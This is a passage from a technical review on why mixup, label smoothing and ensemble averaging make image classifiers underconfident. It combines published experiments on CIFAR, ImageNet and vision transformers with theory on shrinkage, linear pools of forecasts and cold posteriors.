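Wen and colleagues tested whether soft labels alone harm calibration by training all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of label smoothing. ECE rose, most clearly once the smoothing share $\varepsilon$ reached 0.2. They also cite concurrent work in which Yao Qin and others found that combining label smoothing with ensembles worsens calibration.

The harm can therefore occur without blended images. Its size is not surprising. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, every training label gives the true class a probability of 0.8. A network that reproduced those labels on test images would have 80 per cent confidence and about 96 per cent accuracy, a gap of about 16 points before any averaging. Label smoothing had also worsened the calibration of single ResNet-18s in the 2019 experiments, so much of the ensembles' calibration error probably came from their members.

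### Members compared with their average

Most of the experiments above compare an ensemble with soft labels to one without them. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2021) instead compared ensemble members with the average of their predictions, which isolates the effect of averaging. They mainly used small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images or 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, and trained 30 networks for each ensemble.

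The experiments covered three cases that differed in the calibration of the ensemble members, which were underconfident on CIFAR-10, overconfident on CIFAR-100 and close to calibrated on Imagewoof, a set of photographs of ten dog breeds. In all three, averaging the members' predictions lowered confidence relative to accuracy. This improved calibration on CIFAR-100 by reducing overconfidence, but worsened it on the other two datasets.

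Rahaman and Thiery then checked two other ways of obtaining several models, using mixup and the full CIFAR training sets. One was MC-dropout. The other was SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training and draws new networks from it. Each row compares twenty single models with their average:

| Dataset | Method | Mean ECE of single models (%) | ECE of their average (%) |
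|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.17 | 4.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC-dropout | 6.55 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.34 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC-dropout | 4.92 | 9.05 |

Averaging made calibration worse every time, raising ECE by 1 to 4 points, even though these models all come from one training run and so presumably disagree less than independently trained networks do.

The most informative experiment used no mixup at all. Rahaman and Thiery trained ResNets on all of CIFAR-100 and averaged them twice, once as they came out of training and once after temperature scaling had calibrated each member separately:

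| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members as trained | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of these | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Members after temperature scaling | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of these | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |

Averaging improved calibration when the members were overconfident and made it much worse when they were already well calibrated. Any method that calibrates the members before averaging, not only mixup, can therefore produce an underconfident ensemble.

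Ensembling worsened calibration partly because it raised accuracy. The calibrated members were right 71 per cent of the time, with a mean confidence of at most 73 per cent. The ensemble was right 78 per cent of the time, but averaging cannot raise mean confidence above that of the members, so the gain in accuracy alone left a gap of more than 5 points. Disagreement between members, which lowers the confidence of the average, presumably accounts for most of the rest.

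The same arithmetic suggests that even the ensemble with the better ECE, 5.9 per cent, had overcorrected for overconfidence. Its members' mean confidence was at most 80.6 per cent and its accuracy was 78.4 per cent, so the ensemble could be overconfident by at most 2.2 points. An ECE of 5.9 per cent must therefore include underconfidence in some bins, and the ensemble may well have been underconfident overall. The fall in ECE from 9.8 to 5.9 per cent could thus reflect a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence rather than a partial correction of overconfidence.

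Mixup ensembles look better on proper scores, which Wen and colleagues didn't report for theirs. The badly calibrated ensemble had a log loss of 0.859, clearly better than the 1.07 of its well-calibrated members, and its Brier score was also better. Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern with 30 mixup networks on small samples, where averaging greatly improved log loss and the Brier score but made ECE much worse. An underconfident ensemble can therefore give better probabilities overall than its members. Its unadjusted confidence is still wrong, but adjusting the temperature after averaging, as Rahaman and Thiery recommend, corrects most of the error.

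### Vision transformers and other recent networks

The experiments described so far used convolutional networks from the 2010s. More recent work has mostly tested averaging without mixup, and it supports the view that the members' starting point determines the outcome.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) made ensembles from pretrained vision transformers in two ways. The first retrained all the weights of each member. The second used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices that are added to them. The retrained networks were strongly overconfident, whereas a single LoRA network was almost perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100. The experiments also used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, and iNaturalist, which covers about 5,000 species.

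Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained three vision transformers on ImageNet with only crops and flips as augmentation. They also trained UNets, convolutional networks that assign a class to every pixel, on synthetic street scenes. The results of both groups, sorted by the ECE of a single network, are:

| Network and dataset | Members | Single-network ECE (%) | Ensemble ECE (%) |
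|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained transformer, iNaturalist | 4 | 29.3 | 19.9 |
| Retrained transformer, CIFAR-100 | 16 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Retrained transformer, HAM10000 | 16 | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| LoRA transformer, iNaturalist | 4 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| LoRA transformer, HAM10000 | 16 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| LoRA transformer, CIFAR-100 | 16 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 3 | about 1 | about 3 |
| UNet, street scenes | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

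The published ImageNet ECEs of 0.01 and 0.03 are almost certainly fractions, although their column is headed "%". Chance alone would produce an ECE larger than 0.01 per cent on some 50,000 images.

Averaging lowered ECE in all five cases where single networks started at 8.5 per cent or more, and raised it in all three where they started below 2 per cent. Mühlematter and colleagues found that the LoRA ensemble was underconfident on CIFAR-100 but still slightly overconfident on HAM10000. They cite Rahaman and Thiery's explanation that accuracy grows faster than confidence when members are averaged. As in the earlier work, the CIFAR-100 ensemble had better log loss and Brier scores than a single network despite its worse ECE.

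The increases in the last three rows are only 1 to 2 points, compared with the 11 points that Rahaman and Thiery found when they averaged calibrated ResNets. One likely reason is that accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 2.9 points in these cases, compared with 7.6 in theirs. Strong pretrained networks have less room to gain accuracy from ensembling, so ensembling may also harm their calibration less.

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) evaluated deep ensembles of four networks built on DINO, a family of image models pretrained without labels. The ensembles were well calibrated on most datasets but poorly calibrated on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breed photographs, despite good accuracy there. The networks were trained only briefly on that dataset. Short training may have left the members with low confidence, which averaging would then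 have lowered further, but this is a guess without knowing whether the ensembles were overconfident or underconfident.

If the best setting for one network is not the best for an ensemble, it makes sense to tune the ensemble as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this for weight decay, temperature and stopping time on image, graph, tabular and text data. Tuning for the ensemble generally matched or beat tuning for its members, with the clearest benefits for temperature and stopping time. They did not tune mixing strength, but by the same reasoning, an $\alpha$ that calibrates one network will probably be too high for an ensemble of such networks.

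### Augmentation that leaves labels unchanged

If soft labels cause the underconfidence, label-preserving augmentation should be safe. Wen and colleagues argue this for AugMix and conclude that it combines with ensembles "without any calibration issue". Their figures, in per cent, support this for BatchEnsemble but not fully for deep ensembles:

| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
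|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | AugMix | 97.39 | 0.59 | 84.15 | 5.13 |
| Deep ensemble | AugMix and mixup | 97.56 | 2.71 | 84.85 | 6.86 |
| BatchEnsemble | AugMix | 97.36 | 1.02 | 83.57 | 2.96 |
| BatchEnsemble | AugMix and mixup | 97.52 | 1.71 | 83.77 | 4.19 |

With AugMix, BatchEnsemble's ECE improved on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. The deep ensemble's ECE fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.78 to 0.59 per cent, but rose on CIFAR-100, from 2.1 to 5.13 per cent. Wen and colleagues describe AugMix as the best-calibrated augmentation for deep ensembles. That is true compared with mixup, but on CIFAR-100 the ensemble with only crops and flips was better calibrated.

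The direction of that error is uncertain. Their diagrams show no underconfidence with AugMix, but they appear to cover only BatchEnsemble. One explanation, suggested by Rahaman and Thiery's results, is that strong augmentation reduces overfitting, which can leave each member well calibrated, and averaging then makes the ensemble underconfident even without soft labels.

The results for AugMix combined with mixup complicate this account. Deep ensembles trained with both had lower ECE than those trained with mixup alone, at 2.71 against 6.15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6.86 against 9.42 per cent on CIFAR-100. If AugMix simply lowered confidence as mixup does, adding it should have made the underconfidence worse. The extra loss term in AugMix may also play a part, but Wen and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the altered images.

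The same question applies to the UNet result. Lafage and colleagues attribute the ensemble's higher ECE to training augmentation, which consisted of random scaling, crops, colour changes and flips, with no mixup. They did not train an ensemble without augmentation for comparison. A single UNet had an ECE of only 0.5 per cent, so averaging had almost no overconfidence to remove, whatever the reason the network was so well calibrated.

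### A different augmentation for each member

The members of an ordinary ensemble all see the same kind of augmented images. Cooper Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each member a different strength of augmentation, so that the members would differ more. They used a four-member BatchEnsemble of ResNeXt-29 networks and tried three changes to training:

- AugMix, without its extra loss term, at severities from 1 to 4.
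- Adversarial perturbation, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the training loss.
- Stochastic depth, which skips random blocks of layers during training and leaves the images alone.

For comparison, they trained ensembles whose members all drew on the same settings. ECE on validation images, in per cent, was:

| Change to training | CIFAR-10, same settings | CIFAR-10, varied | CIFAR-100, same settings | CIFAR-100, varied |
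|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.48 | 1.41 | 4.76 | 4.69 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 1.34 | 1.29 | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Stochastic depth | 1.70 | 1.45 | 9.91 | 8.50 |

Varied settings gave lower ECE in five of the six comparisons, though the paper states the opposite in one sentence, apparently by mistake. For AugMix and adversarial perturbation, the differences are too small to be very informative with 5,000 validation images. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is therefore weak on ordinary test data, although varied settings did better more consistently on corrupted images.

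Adding stochastic depth, which changes neither the images nor the labels, raised the BatchEnsemble's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 5.04 per cent to at least 8.5 per cent. Keeping labels intact therefore doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble. Cooper Stickland and Murray don't report whether these ensembles were over- or underconfident, so this may be a different problem from the one mixup causes.

Leaving some images unaltered also helped. When AugMix changed every image, ECE was 1.38 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.07 per cent on CIFAR-100. When it left one image in eight unaltered, ECE fell to 1.26 and 4.47 per cent. The improvement is modest but makes sense, because the network then trains on some images that look like the test images.

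Researchers still train ensemble members on different augmentations, but mostly for reasons other than calibration. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024) reports that giving each member its own augmentation increased uncertainty on unfamiliar images. *EnsAug* (2026) trains one specialist network per augmentation on recordings of human motion so that the members make different mistakes. Averaging members that disagree more gives less confident predictions, so this approach should suit overconfident members better than already calibrated ones.

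## Theory of why mixed labels and model averaging lower confidence

In the experiments, mixup and averaging both lowered confidence relative to accuracy. Mixup lowers confidence by changing the labels a network learns from, while averaging lowers it whenever the ensemble's members disagree about the predicted class, even if each member is perfectly calibrated.

### Mixup as shrinkage plus noise

Mixup draws a new partner and a new weight for each example at every step, so its loss is hard to compare with that of plain training. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrote it as plain training on altered data. Take the image with the larger share of a blend and call its weight $w$, which lies between 1/2 and 1 and has mean $\bar w$. Averaged over all partners and weights, an image $x_i$ and its label $y_i$ become

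$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{w}\,(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{w}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the mean image and mean label of the training set. Both shrink towards their means by the same factor. Any single blend differs from this average because of its particular partner and weight, and these differences average to zero. Mixup is therefore exactly equivalent to plain training on shrunken examples with zero-mean noise added to images and labels.

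When $\alpha = 1$, the larger weight is uniform between 1/2 and 1, so $\bar w$ is 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the mean label gives each class 0.1, so the average target is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775 for the true class and 0.025 for each other class. These targets are a little softer than those from label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the level at which Wen and colleagues saw clear harm to ensembles. When $\alpha = 0.2$, the average target for the true class is 0.91.

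These soft labels do not by themselves force low confidence on unmixed images, because mixup also pulls the images toward the average image. The network learns the target of 0.775 for an image three quarters of the way from the average image to the original. If its output rose linearly from 0.1 at the average image, it would reach 0.1 + 0.675/0.75 = 1.0 at the original. Carratino and colleagues prove that this cancellation is exact for linear least-squares regression, where mixup gives the same model as training without it.

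A softmax classifier is not linear, so it recovers only part of the confidence. To give the true class a probability of 0.775 and the others 0.025 each, its logit for the true class must exceed the others by $\ln 31 \approx 3.43$. Suppose the logits grow in proportion to the distance from the average image. The gap at the original image is then 3.43/0.75 = 4.58, which corresponds to a confidence of 91.5 per cent, below the accuracy of a good network on CIFAR-10. The accuracy and ECE of the ResNet-18 that Thulasidasan and colleagues trained with $\alpha = 1$ imply a mean confidence between 86 and 94 per cent. The calculation ignores the noise, so the agreement is only rough.

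Carratino and colleagues also prove a minimum level of uncertainty for a linear model with softmax outputs. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. If one shrinks only the labels, the average entropy of the predictions on the training data is at least

$$\bar{w}\,\bar{H}_{\text{plain}} + (1-\bar{w})\,H(\bar{y})$$

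where $\bar{H}_{\text{plain}}$ is the average entropy after plain training. In the ten-class example the last term is 0.25 × ln 10 = 0.58. A prediction that gives one class 89 per cent and spreads the rest evenly has about that entropy. Even if plain training made the model completely certain, then, the softened labels would keep this much uncertainty in its average prediction.

Mixup's noise also affects how the network responds to small input changes. The same partner image and mixing weight determine the noise in both the image and the label, so the two are correlated. Using a second-order approximation of the loss, Carratino and colleagues show that this correlation pushes the network to respond to such changes as a good linear model would. They trained a LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, leaving out one numerically unstable term. Its loss and accuracy closely followed those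 of real mixup, and its predictions were less confident than those of a network with plain training. Real mixup lowered confidence more than label smoothing did in the same network, though this comparison depends on the amount of smoothing.

This part of the theory may explain why blended images with one-class labels improved calibration so little in the 2019 experiments. The pressure towards a linear response vanishes once a prediction is close to 0 or 1. Soft labels keep predictions away from those extremes, so the pressure continues throughout training. Carratino and colleagues proposed this only as a possible explanation and did not test it separately.

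### Undoing the shrinkage at test time

A mixup network learns a mapping from shrunken images to shrunken labels, but at test time it normally receives full-contrast images. Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking each test image in the same way and then expanding the network's output $f$:

$$\text{pred}(x) = \bar{y}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\bar{w}}\right) + \frac{1}{\bar{w}}\, f\bigl(\bar{w}x + (1-\bar{w})\bar{x}\bigr)$$

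When the classes are balanced, the first term adds the same amount to every logit, so the softmax cancels it. The correction then reduces to temperature scaling with $T = \bar w$, applied to a slightly faded image. The mixing strength determines the temperature, for example 0.75 at $\alpha = 1$, so the method needs no held-out data. If the network's logits scale exactly with its input and the data are centred on zero, the correction changes nothing, because fading the image cancels the expansion of the output.

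The rescaling improved accuracy, log loss and ECE overall for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results depended on the mixing strength and the test images. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of the original ones. Each cell gives ECE in per cent without and then with rescaling:

| Test images | $\alpha$ = 0.25 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 |
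|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.4 → 2.9 | 7.1 → 2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.4 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.5 → 10.4 | 7.9 → 11.0 |

The large improvement at $\alpha = 0.5$ on ordinary ImageNet suggests that the network was underconfident before rescaling. At $\alpha = 0.25$ there was little underconfidence to correct, and ECE rose slightly, although log loss still improved. The same rescaling always made plain networks worse, as expected, because they have no shrinkage to undo.

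Rescaling also raised ECE on both shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, where accuracy was about 66 and 47 per cent respectively, compared with 78 per cent on the original test images. Confidence that is too low for ordinary photographs can be right, or even too high, for harder ones, and raising it then worsens calibration. On corrupted CIFAR images, ordinary mixup's advantage over the rescaled version grew as the corruption became more severe. The correction's weakness is that it depends only on $\alpha$, not on whether the network is underconfident.

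### When lower confidence is the right correction

Shrinkage explains why mixup lowers confidence, but whether confidence should fall depends on how overconfident the network would be without mixup. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

The model has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a list of $p$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The classifier computes an estimate $\hat\mu$ of $\mu$ by averaging $x_i y_i$ over $n$ training examples. It predicts the sign of $\hat\mu^\top x$ and takes the log-odds of class +1 to be $2\hat\mu^\top x/\sigma^2$.

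Overconfidence arises because the estimate contains sampling noise. Each coordinate of $\hat\mu$ has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which adds about $\sigma^2 p/n$ to its squared length. The estimate is therefore too long, and the log-odds are too large. With $S$ for the squared length of the true mean $\mu$, calibrated log-odds are the classifier's log-odds multiplied by

$$\frac{\hat\mu^\top \mu}{\lVert\hat\mu\rVert^2} \approx \frac{S}{S + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

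Mixup multiplies them by a different number. The product of a blended input and its blended label contains $\lambda^2 x_i y_i$ and $(1-\lambda)^2 x_j y_j$, and the cross terms nearly cancel because the classes are balanced. The estimate therefore shrinks by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$. For $\lambda$ drawn from Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) this average is

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1}$$

which is 0.86 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2/3 at $\alpha = 1$. It never falls below one half.

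Mixup calibrates the classifier when the two multipliers are equal. Take $S$ and $\sigma$ equal to 1 and an input for which the plain classifier has log-odds of 3, or a confidence of 95.3 per cent:

| $p/n$ | Calibrated multiplier | Plain confidence (%) | Mixup confidence, $\alpha$ = 1 (%) | Calibrated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 95.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
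| 2 | 0.33 | 95.3 | 88.1 | 73.1 |

With two examples per parameter, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ calibrates the classifier exactly. With a hundred examples per parameter, the plain classifier is almost calibrated, and mixup makes it underconfident by 7 points. With two parameters per example, mixup removes only part of the overconfidence.

Setting the two multipliers equal also gives the best mixing strength. If $r = \sigma^2 p/(nS)$, the ratio of the noise to the signal in the estimate, then

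$$\alpha = \frac{r}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r < 1$$

The best mixing strength is 1 at $r = 0.5$, about 0.11 at $r = 0.1$, and about 0.01 at $r = 0.01$. When $r$ is 1 or more, no mixing strength lowers confidence enough.

Zhang and colleagues prove three theorems that match this pattern. Some choice of the Beta distribution gives mixup a lower ECE than plain training, with high probability for large $p$ and $n$, when $p/n$ lies in a suitable range and $\mu$ is not too long (Theorem 3.1). Any fixed mixing strength gives mixup a higher ECE when $p/n$ is close enough to zero (Theorem 3.2). Adding a very small amount of mixup lowers ECE if $\mu$ is long enough, and the reduction is larger when $p/n$ is larger (Theorem 3.3). Theorems 3.2 and 3.3 are consistent because a tiny amount of mixing can help a nearly calibrated classifier that a fixed amount would overcorrect.

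Another theorem covers test data whose class means have moved. If the means move closer together, the true log-odds fall and the classifier becomes more overconfident, so lowering its confidence still helps. Mixup can stop helping if the classes move far enough apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested the link with model size by training fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1$, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered ECE for the larger networks and could raise it for small ones. This fits the theorems, but it also fits the simpler explanation that mixup helps networks that start out overconfident. In the solvable model the two explanations are the same, because a larger $p/n$ matters only because it makes the plain classifier more overconfident.

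The theorems simplify real training in several ways. The classifier computes an average instead of learning by gradient descent, and mixup changes the length of $\hat\mu$ but hardly its direction. Mixup in this model is therefore just temperature scaling with $T = (2\alpha+1)/(\alpha+1)$ and leaves the predicted classes almost unchanged, whereas real mixup also changes which examples a network gets right. Zhang and colleagues extend Theorem 3.1 to inputs that are a more complicated function of normal variables, but only if the classifier can learn an approximate inverse of that function. The two classes also overlap in a simple, symmetric way. A theorem by Chidambaram and Ge covers overlapping classes for which a single temperature is not enough.

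The ratio $p/n$ should not be taken literally for deep networks either. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the ratio is above 200. With $S$ and $\sigma$ equal to 1, every mixing strength would then be too weak, yet real ResNet-18s became underconfident at $\alpha = 1$. The result is useful qualitatively, in that the right amount of mixup depends on how much a network's confidence exceeds what its training data support. A value that works for one dataset can be far too strong for another.

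### Why averaging lowers confidence

If an ensemble predicts class $\hat k$, its confidence is the average probability that its members give to $\hat k$. No member can give $\hat k$ more probability than it gives its own top class, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(\hat{k} \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_m(k \mid x)$$

Wu and Gales base their analysis on the fact that an ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences. The two are equal when all members have the same top class, so the ensemble's confidence is lower than the average only on inputs where members disagree about the predicted class. For example, if one of two members gives "cat" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.55, the ensemble's confidence is 0.75, the average of theirs.

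Rahaman and Thiery explain the effect through entropy instead. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of averaged predictions is at least the average of their entropies. The two predictions for "cat" have entropies of 0.20 and 0.69, which average 0.44, but the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.56. Averaging therefore raises entropy here without changing average confidence. ECE is computed from confidence, not entropy, so the inequality for the top class explains the calibration results more directly.

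A lower confidence need not be a worse one. What matters is how it compares with accuracy, and the ensemble's confidence gap splits into three parts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{ens}} = \text{gap}_{\text{mem}} + (\text{acc}_{\text{ens}} - \text{acc}_{\text{mem}}) + (\text{conf}_{\text{mem}} - \text{conf}_{\text{ens}})$$

The subscript "mem" stands for an average over members. The gain in accuracy is normally positive, which is usually why people build ensembles, and the loss of confidence is never negative. Averaging therefore pushes the gap towards underconfidence. An ensemble has no overall gap only if its members are overconfident by exactly the sum of this gain and loss.

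Wu and Gales show (Proposition 1) that if the members and the ensemble all have a confidence gap of zero over the whole dataset, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. This is because the ensemble's accuracy equals its confidence, which is at most the members' mean confidence, and that equals their mean accuracy. So if members without a gap form an ensemble that is more accurate than they are on average, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy.

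Any classifier that is calibrated at every level of confidence also has a zero gap over the whole dataset, so the proposition also rules out a perfectly calibrated ensemble that is more accurate than its perfectly calibrated members. Wu and Gales are more cautious about individual levels of confidence, because the inputs at a given level usually differ between the ensemble and its members, and the bound on accuracy need not hold at each level.

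Their Proposition 2 seems to contradict this, but its condition constrains confidence little. If each member's average probability for every class matches how common that class is, the same holds for the ensemble, because the ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes is always 70 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly over both classes. Its average probability for each class is 50 per cent, as the condition requires, yet it is underconfident by 20 percentage points.

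Wu and Gales also tested for the effect on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of LeNets, DenseNets and ResNets. They chose temperatures that calibrated the members and then averaged their predictions. All three ensembles were underconfident.

### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Statisticians studied this problem before deep ensembles existed, because weather forecasters and economists also average probabilities. They call the weighted average a linear pool. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) covers forecasts of other quantities as well as yes-or-no events, and credits Hora (2004) with a similar result for two density forecasts.

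Averaging forecasts fails because it does not let independent evidence add up. Suppose two doctors start from even odds that a patient has a disease, and each runs a different test that raises the probability to 80 per cent. Each test has multiplied the odds by 4. If the tests err independently, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 94 per cent, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80 per cent.

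*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) quantifies the effect by comparing the score that a forecast's own probabilities imply with the score it achieves. For a linear pool of calibrated forecasts, the difference is twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. With squared error as the score, disagreement is the variance of the forecasts' probabilities. The pool's underconfidence therefore grows as the forecasts differ more, and is zero if they always give the same probabilities. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) likewise links more diverse forecasts to a loss of sharpness and possible underconfidence.

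Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that a linear pool, which is a weighted average of forecasts, needs recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated. They recalibrate the averaged probability by fitting a nonlinear function based on the Beta distribution. Rahaman and Thiery also recommend averaging first and recalibrating afterward for neural networks.

### An example with three classifiers

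Three classifiers choose between two equally common classes. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, always has a confidence of 80 per cent, and errs independently of the others. All three are calibrated. Averaging their probabilities gives:

| Members' predictions | Share of inputs (%) | Ensemble confidence (%) | Ensemble accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 52 | 80 | 98.5 |
| Two against one | 48 | 60 | 80 |
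| All inputs | 100 | 70.4 | 89.6 |

The ensemble is 9.6 points more accurate and 9.6 points less confident than its members, so its confidence gap is +19.2 points. It is underconfident both when the members agree and when they disagree. Disagreement between the members therefore accounts for only half of the gap. The other half comes from the gain in accuracy, which the ensemble's confidence does not reflect.

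The example also illustrates the rule about twice the disagreement. The ensemble's probabilities imply an average squared error of 0.198 for the probability of one class, but the actual error is 0.122. The difference of 0.077 is twice the average variance of the members' probabilities, which is 0.038.

Adding more members would widen the gap between accuracy and confidence. With a very large number of independent classifiers, about 80 per cent would assign the true class a probability of 0.8, and the rest would assign it 0.2. The ensemble would almost always be right, but its confidence would approach 68 per cent.

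Real networks share many of their errors, since they learn from the same images and find the same ones hard. To imitate this, suppose that all three members give the same answer on three quarters of the inputs, right 80 per cent of the time, and err independently on the rest. The next table also varies the members' confidence while keeping their accuracy at 80 per cent:

| Member confidence (%) | Member gap (points) | Ensemble gap, independent errors | Ensemble gap, mostly shared errors |
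|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +10.0 | +26.0 | +14.0 |
| 80 | 0 | +19.2 | +4.8 |
| 95 | −15.0 | +9.0 | −9.0 |

Heavy mixup tends to make ensemble members underconfident, and averaging them makes the ensemble even more underconfident, as Wen and colleagues observed. When members are overconfident, with 95 per cent confidence, averaging corrects part of their overconfidence if they share most of their errors, but overshoots and makes the ensemble underconfident if their errors are independent.

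When models make the same errors, averaging them raises accuracy less and lowers confidence less, which may be why it did so little harm to the calibration of pretrained transformers.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty about the model

Wen and colleagues explain the harm from mixup in ensembles by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is inherent in the task. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that careful people would label it differently, and more training data would not resolve the disagreement. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from not knowing which network is right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate.

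On this view, soft labels conflate label uncertainty with model uncertainty. They train a network to treat the labels as uncertain, although most images in common benchmarks have one clear answer. A single network has no other way to represent model uncertainty, so the softening can usefully reduce its overconfidence. An ensemble already represents model uncertainty through the disagreement of its members, and may not need the softening.

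A Bayesian averages predictions over the possible settings of a network's weights, weighting each setting by its posterior probability, which combines prior beliefs with how well that setting explains the training data. A single network's prediction doesn't account for the chance that its weights are wrong, so it tends to be overconfident, and averaging corrects for this. But if mixup or temperature scaling has already calibrated each network, its confidence already reflects errors due to wrong weights, so averaging the networks corrects for the same uncertainty twice.

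Wen and colleagues illustrate the result with small three-layer networks on an artificial dataset of five clusters. An ensemble of four plain networks was extremely confident everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, even in a region near the centre where one would expect more doubt. The ensemble of mixup networks was confident only in a narrow area around the training clusters. Plain ensembles can remain overconfident in some regions, while mixup can lower confidence too much almost everywhere.

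The evidence does not strongly support this explanation. The harm that Wen and colleagues found with label smoothing is consistent with it, but any method that lowers the members' confidence would have a similar effect. Rahaman and Thiery trained members on one-class labels, calibrated each with a temperature, and still got an underconfident ensemble. Confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty can therefore cause underconfidence, but is not necessary for it.

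A better test would compare ensembles on clean data with ensembles on data whose labels are ambiguous. If the explanation is right, soft labels should do less harm on the ambiguous data, provided they match the degree of ambiguity. The label-smoothing experiment used only CIFAR-10, so it cannot show whether this is true.

### Augmentation in Bayesian averaging

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, also assume that benchmarks such as CIFAR contain almost no data uncertainty. They find that methods that average the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior can be underconfident even without soft labels.

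Under standard assumptions, a single label is weak evidence of the class probabilities. If all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, observing one label raises the expected probability of that class to only $2/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With 100 classes, this is about 2 per cent. A real network's prior is not uniform, so its actual confidence can be much higher or lower, but the usual model has no setting for specifying that the labels are reliable.

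Researchers can add such a setting by raising the likelihood, which measures how well a network explains the training labels, to a power $1/T$. When $T$ is below 1, the result is called a "cold" posterior, and it counts each label as if it had occurred $1/T$ times. At $T$ = 0.01 each label counts 100 times, and the expected probability in the 100-class example rises to 50.5 per cent. This temperature changes the weight given to the training data, not the logits of a finished network.

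Label-preserving augmentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose each image has $K$ altered versions $t_1(x), \dots, t_K(x)$, such as crops and flips, and the sampling method picks one at random at each step. Kapoor and colleagues show that the method then draws network weights $\theta$ from

$$p_{\text{aug}}(\theta) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\bigl(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), \theta\bigr)^{1/K}$$

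Each altered image counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. This weighting gives a "warm" posterior, with temperature $K$ relative to treating every altered image as a separate example, and networks sampled from it fit the training labels less confidently.

In an artificial two-spirals problem, adding random flips made a Bayesian network fit its training data worse, and a temperature of 0.1 restored a nearly perfect fit. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard model was most accurate at a temperature of about 0.001. A modified model, built from the start on the assumption that labels are reliable, did nearly as well at a temperature of 1. Kapoor and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which removing augmentation eliminated the advantage of cold posteriors.

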